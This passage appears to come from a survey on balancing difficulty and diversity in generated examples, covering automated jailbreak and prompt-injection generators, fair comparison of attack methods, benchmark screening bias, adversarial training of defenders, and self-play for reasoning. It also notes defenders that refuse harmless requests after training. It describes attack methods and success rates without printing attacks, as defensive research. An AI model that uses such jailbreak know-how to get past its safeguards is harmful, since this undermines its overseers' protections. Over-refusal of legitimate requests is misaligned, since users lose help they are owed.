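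Much of the extra diversity may be noise. The prompts the paper lists as drawing the most toxic replies mostly contain strings of unrelated obscenities in several languages, with scraps of code. Text like that rarely repeats a word pair, so it scores very well on both measures. If fidelity were a third goal, as in Jailbreak-Zero, ToxiPrompt might no longer dominate the others. Human raters found the replies to its prompts the most harmful (0.85, compared with 0.52 for CALM), but they saw only 20 examples per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful.

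ToxiPrompt's lead is also smaller on some targets. On Mistral, its harmonic mean is 26% higher than that of the GFlowNet, the best older method, and their toxicity scores are nearly equal (0.546 and 0.543). Lee and Lee report an improvement of up to 55% over the best older method on other model families, but that figure compares ToxiPrompt with CALM on Mistral, where CALM scored lower than the GFlowNet.

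### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should get the same budget, and the unit used to measure it can affect the results. Hu and colleagues compared Jailbreak-Zero with an older method that refines prompts step by step. The older method succeeded on 56.5% of goals against GPT-4o when both used the same number of attacker queries, but on only 39% when both used the same number of tokens. Jailbreak-Zero reached 98% in both comparisons. Neither budget seems to include the replies from smaller stand-in models that Jailbreak-Zero uses to choose its best prompts.

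The budget can even reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites requests repeatedly with one that uses a fixed template. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while the template attack succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were allowed up to five replies, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% of goals and the template attack on 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget, which would show where one method overtakes another.

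A fair comparison also requires equal selection effort. A method that writes ten examples and keeps the hardest has an advantage over one that writes a single example, even if its generator is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a simple fix for the lopsided comparison between 392 sampled answers and one. The rival method had produced 500 versions of each attack during its search, so the researchers could have tested 392 of those and counted a goal as reached if any worked. ToxiPrompt also samples several candidates at test time and keeps the most toxic one that is novel enough. If the older methods didn't get the same selection, part of ToxiPrompt's lead comes from that step.

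The comparison should also include requests with no attack, given the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times, and a language model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

Tuning is also a form of selection. A method plotted at twenty settings has more chances of a lucky result than one plotted at two, and adding points can never lower a method's hypervolume. Testers can limit this advantage by giving every method the same number of settings, choosing settings on one set of goals, and reporting results on another.

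All methods need to be scored by the same accurate judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks through little-used languages ranked first of eight, at 96.0%, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model assessed the replies. On one target, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. Even a shared judge can favour one method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks containing meaningless strings may draw garbled replies, which judges are prone to count as successes, so a person should check a sample of replies for each method.

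One run per method is too few, because results vary with both the test goals and the training run. To measure the variation from test goals, Tava redrew the 26 goals at random 2,000 times and recalculated diversity each time. Each draw used the same goals for the trained and untrained attackers, so that an unusual goal affected both. In one run, diversity had fallen to 0.67 of its starting value after eight rounds, but the 95% interval reached 0.754, just above the study's limit of 0.75, so the run didn't yet count as having narrowed. This interval doesn't measure variation between training runs, so every method also needs several of them. To compare methods, a tester could recompute the front for every redraw and report how often each method is on it.

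Finally, diversity figures are easiest to compare at equal success rates. Tava's rule for narrowing required success to rise by at least ten percentage points, which excluded generators that had broken down. In Tava's follow-up study, halving the learning rate seemed to preserve diversity when the runs were compared at iteration 12, but not when they were compared at the same success rate. DiveR-CT's results at matched success rates are a good model. If two methods never reach exactly the same rate, a tester can estimate the missing diversity figure from neighbouring points on their curves.

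### Averages that depend on the other methods

Researchers who use several diversity measures often combine them by standardizing. For each measure, they subtract the mean over all the methods and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\bar x}{s}.$$

Zouhar and colleagues plot diversity as each method's average $z$ over embedding distance, chrF, topics, error types and different words. Because $\bar x$ and $s$ are calculated from the methods being compared, a method's position changes when others are added or removed. On their figures, seedless MT-breaker averages about −0.32 among all eight methods. Without the three zero-shot methods, which are mostly less varied, its average falls to −0.98, even though its texts haven't changed.

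With a single measure, standardizing stretches and shifts the scale but never changes the order. With an average of several measures, even the order of two methods can depend on a third:

| | Embedding distance | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.30 | 100 |
| Method Q | 0.20 | 140 |
| Third method, first version | 0.25 | 400 |
| Third method, second version | 0.90 | 120 |

If the comparison includes the first version of the third method, its 400 topics make the standard deviation for topics so large that Q leads P in topics by only 0.3 standard deviations. P leads in embedding distance by 2.4, so P ranks as more diverse. With the second version, Q leads in topics by 2.4 and P leads in embedding distance by 0.3, so Q ranks as more diverse even though neither P nor Q has changed.

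A tester can avoid this by taking the mean and standard deviation from a group of datasets that stays the same when new methods are added. The scores still depend on the choice of group, so the raw value of each measure should appear beside the average.

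## Choosing the balance for testing or for training

Which point on the Pareto front is best depends on what the examples are for.

### Finding the worst case

A tester who wants to know how badly a model can fail needs only one very hard example. Difficulty therefore matters most, and the useful comparison between generators is their hardest example rather than their average. Suppose one generator's examples have an average difficulty of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's have an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 12. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the hardest of 100 examples will score about 72.5 with the first generator and 80 with the second. Some variety is therefore useful even when the goal is to find a single hard example. A simple way to get it is to restart the search from several seeds and keep only the hardest result.

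### Mapping weaknesses

A developer who wants a list of things to fix needs the search to find every weakness at least once. If a weakness shows up in a share $q$ of a generator's examples, a set of $n$ independent examples misses it with probability $(1-q)^n$. With a thousand examples, that probability is 37% when $q$ is 0.1%, but under 1% when $q$ is 0.5%. If most of the generator's examples follow one pattern, $q$ is lower for other weaknesses, so diversity matters more than difficulty at this stage. Once the list is made, the developer can look for the hardest example of each weakness.

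Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for easy questions that the best models still get wrong. The Google team started from questions that people find simple but some model had got wrong, and turned each into a family of four related questions, 544 in all. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The team tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%.

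If four independent answers are each right 97% of the time, all four will be right 89% of the time. Scattered errors would therefore produce most of the drop, and the best models don't seem to have a few families that they always fail. A tester who asks each question only once will miss many of these errors.

### What a cluster of failures means

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but the significance of that figure depends on how many of the questions were visual. If 30% were, the error rate on visual questions was about 6.3 times the rate on the others. If 60% were, it was 1.8 times, and if 73% were, the rates were equal.

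Keeping only the questions a model got wrong can also exaggerate a real difference in its error rates. Suppose easy visual and easy text questions are equally common, and a model gets 10% of the visual ones and 2% of the text ones wrong, at random. Visual questions then account for 83% of its errors, so a designer who keeps only the questions the model got wrong will have five visual questions for every text question. When the model tries those questions again, visual ones will account for 96% of its errors.

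Other evidence suggests that the visual weakness is real. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, regardless of how models did on them, and models still showed consistent weaknesses. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles, misreading the screen caused 57.1% of failures, while trouble operating it caused 7.4%. Even on tasks meant to test mentally rotating or folding an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures. But neither benchmark compares vision with plain text, so the size of the gap is still uncertain.

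A developer can reasonably start work on the visual errors. A tester who wants to find all the failure modes should spend more attempts on the other areas, because 27% of the errors is probably too few to show how many there are in those areas.

### Ranking models

Ranking models requires broad questions that are hard enough to separate them and not tailored to any of them. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, strongly favoured difficulty. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the exam's designers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When they released it in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. Much of the exam's difficulty came from this selection rule, so the low scores don't show how well the models would answer expert questions in general.

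A rule like this also works against the models that took part in the screening. Suppose $m$ equally good models each fail a share $p$ of questions, independently, and a designer keeps every question that at least one of them failed. If their answers don't change, each of those models fails a share

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^m}$$

of the kept questions. With ten models and $p=5\%$, that is 12.5%, while an equally good model from outside the group still fails only 5%. Screening with a single model is the extreme case, which is why MT-breaker's designers warn against ranking models on texts tailored to one target. A fair ranking should use one group of models to choose the questions and a different group to compete, or choose questions without looking at any model's answers.

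A stricter score can separate strong models without harder questions. The top five models on *Humanity’s First Exam* were within about 2 points of each other on single tries, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. However, the 544 questions form only 136 families. If each family counts once, the standard error of a consistency score is about 3 points, so models with adjacent ranks could easily change order.

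### Training a model to resist attacks

Repetitive examples do more damage in training than in a search for the worst case, because a model trained on attacks should also resist attacks it has never seen. Zhao and colleagues collected successful attacks from a generator trained only for success, the curiosity-driven generator, and DiveR-CT, which treats success as a threshold. They paired each attack with a refusal and trained copies of a small chat model on each generator's pairs, mixed with twice as many ordinary instructions. The models trained on DiveR-CT's attacks were best at resisting harmful requests from outside datasets, and those trained on attacks from the success-only generator were worst.

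The success-only generator had the highest success rate, but this gave it no advantage because Zhao and colleagues discarded every generator's failed attacks. The other two generators succeeded about equally often (69%), so the difference between the models trained on their attacks probably comes from the greater variety of DiveR-CT's attacks. But the trained model was a version of GPT-2, and the four tests of general ability don't measure whether it had also started refusing harmless requests.

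The defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained against an attacker that had come to use only a few framings. The table shows how often attacks from four test sets succeeded against it, and how many requests it answered from two sets of harmless requests designed to look harmful. All the defenders started as Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender together, but with a different algorithm.

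| Defender | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |

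With the larger attacker, training cut successful attacks by 75% on HarmBench and 93% on WildGuardTest, but by only 39% on DAN, whose attacks were unlike the ones in training. The paper suggests that the reduction on DAN may have been smaller because the training attacks were too narrow.

A stronger attacker didn't solve this problem. Moving from the 7B to the 14B attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak, but it changed results on DAN by less than 2 points, and repeated runs there vary by nearly 6. The larger attacker also made the defender refuse more harmless requests.

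AdvGame's defender did much better on DAN, though its XSTest score suggests that part of its resistance may be a general reluctance to answer. The paper doesn't compare how varied the two methods' attacks are, so the link between narrow attacks and the DAN result is a plausible guess. The paper proposes training the attacker against several defenders and adding varied attacks from outside sources to the defender's training. The outside attacks could help even if the attacker's own attacks stay narrow.

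OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied set of defenders. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting while still finishing their original tasks (OpenAI, 2026). The company says that as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find "stronger and more diverse attacks". The "stronger" part of that claim has good support. On scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

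OpenAI's July 2026 announcement gives no measure of diversity. In Tava's much smaller runs, updating the target only delayed the narrowing. GPT-Red is better protected against narrowing than Tava's attacker was, because its training covers many defenders, goals and settings. A tester who only updates the target can't count on the same result as GPT-Red.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works on the finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this rate measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples. A newly trained attacker would be a better test, because the model that Rainbow Teaming repaired also resisted prompts from earlier searches but was still vulnerable to a new one.

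On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, a somewhat broader check, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. But the company doesn't report results for a version trained on equally strong, narrower attacks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from variety.

### Training a model to reason

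For teaching a model to reason, the hardest questions are usually a poor choice. Under GRPO, a group of attempts teaches nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, then $J$ independent attempts include both a success and a failure with probability

$$1-p^J-(1-p)^J.$$

In six attempts, the chance that a model gets at least one right answer and one wrong answer is 97% for a question it solves half the time and 11% for one it solves 2% of the time. A question that a model almost never gets right may also be labeled with the wrong answer.

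Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, built a rule for this into PasoDoble, which trains two models together. The Proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The Solver attempts it several times. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that match the Proposer's answer, and $d$ the share of recent questions that the new one doesn't resemble, judged by the words they have in common. The Proposer earns

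$$r=\begin{cases}1.1-p+0.2\,d & \text{if } p>0.2 \text{ and } d\ge 0.3,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward rises with difficulty up to the limit and then drops to zero. With $d=0.9$, the reward is 0.28 for a question the Solver always gets right, 0.95 for one it gets right a third of the time, and zero for one it gets right once in six attempts.

To check the limit, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini answer a sample of the questions. Its answers matched the Proposer's on 90% of the questions that the Solver always got right, 31% of those at or below the limit, and 73% of those in between. The Proposer's answers to most of the questions that looked hardest were apparently wrong.

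The diversity rule is lenient, since a question can resemble up to 70% of recent ones and still earn a reward. Even so, removing the diversity reward lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter Solver's average on six maths tests from 38.3% to 34.7%. With an untrained Proposer, the average was 36.1%. Training the Proposer for difficulty alone may therefore be worse than not training it, although the 1.4-point gap could be chance.

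Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, use one model both to write problems and to solve them, starting from "What is 1+1?" The model's most common answer counts as correct. A problem earns the most for difficulty when about 70% of attempts agree on the answer, and nothing when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. A diversity reward pays for distance from the most similar earlier problem, and another term favours problems with long solutions. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

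| Version | Concepts covered | Maths accuracy | General reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.58% | 14.31% |
| Trained without the diversity reward | 3,328 | 26.84% | 14.52% |
| Trained with it | 5,914 | 29.57% | 17.02% |

The diversity reward accounts for about two thirds of the gain in maths and nearly all of the gain in general reasoning, which the model wasn't trained on. This is stronger evidence that diversity helps training than the number of concepts covered, because a generator can cover more concepts without improving the model trained on its examples.

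Making the problems harder made them less useful for training. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the limit on agreement from 50% to 10%, GPT-5's success rate on the problems fell from 90% to 78%. But GPT-5 also agreed with the recorded answer on only 42% of the problems, down from 71%, and the trained model's maths accuracy fell to 25.97%, barely above its accuracy before training.

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) keeps the problems in an archive with one cell for each setting, such as economic or recreational. Each cell holds the problem with the highest *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that the current model gets right. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and is zero when the model always or never succeeds. The model fills the archive by rewriting stored problems, which can mean moving a problem to a new setting, adding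 irrelevant details or changing the mathematics.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Familiar problems | Harder familiar problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Archive limited to the original problems | 87.6% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
| Archive with new settings | 94.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Archive with all three kinds of change | 94.1% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

Choosing learnable problems from the original collection didn't help, and it did real harm on harder problems. New settings helped with familiar problems but not with MATH-500, a test of less familiar ones. The version that also changed the mathematics scored highest on MATH-500, but its lead was well within the margin of error of about 4 points. This pattern fits the finding in R-Diverse that questions with new wording often exercised the same skill.

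The learnability score also became less reliable as the model improved. Problems with higher scores were less likely to be invalid before training, but more likely to be invalid after it. Röpke and colleagues think that a stronger model has trouble writing new problems that are both valid and hard for it, so flawed problems make up a larger share of those that score as learnable. Anyone who uses a solve rate to choose problems should therefore keep checking a sample of the answers with a different model.

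### Matching the balance to the use

| Use | Preferred balance | Suitable guardrail | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the worst case | Difficulty first, judged by the hardest valid example | A few restarts from different seeds | Another restart soon finds a much worse failure |
| Mapping weaknesses | Diversity first, counted over valid failures | A list of goals or an archive | One cause explains most of the failures, or outside testers keep finding new kinds |
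| Ranking models | Broad coverage at a difficulty that separates the models | Varied seeds, with questions chosen using models that aren't in the ranking | The order changes when a different model does the screening |
| Training a model to resist attacks | Strong attacks with as much variety as possible | Varied goals and defenders, strong repairs with restarts, and some attacks from outside | The model resists familiar attacks but not new ones, or refuses harmless requests |
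| Training a model to reason | Medium difficulty for the current model, with varied skills | No reward for questions that are too rarely solved or too similar to earlier ones | Many recorded answers are wrong, or test scores fall while the questions get harder |
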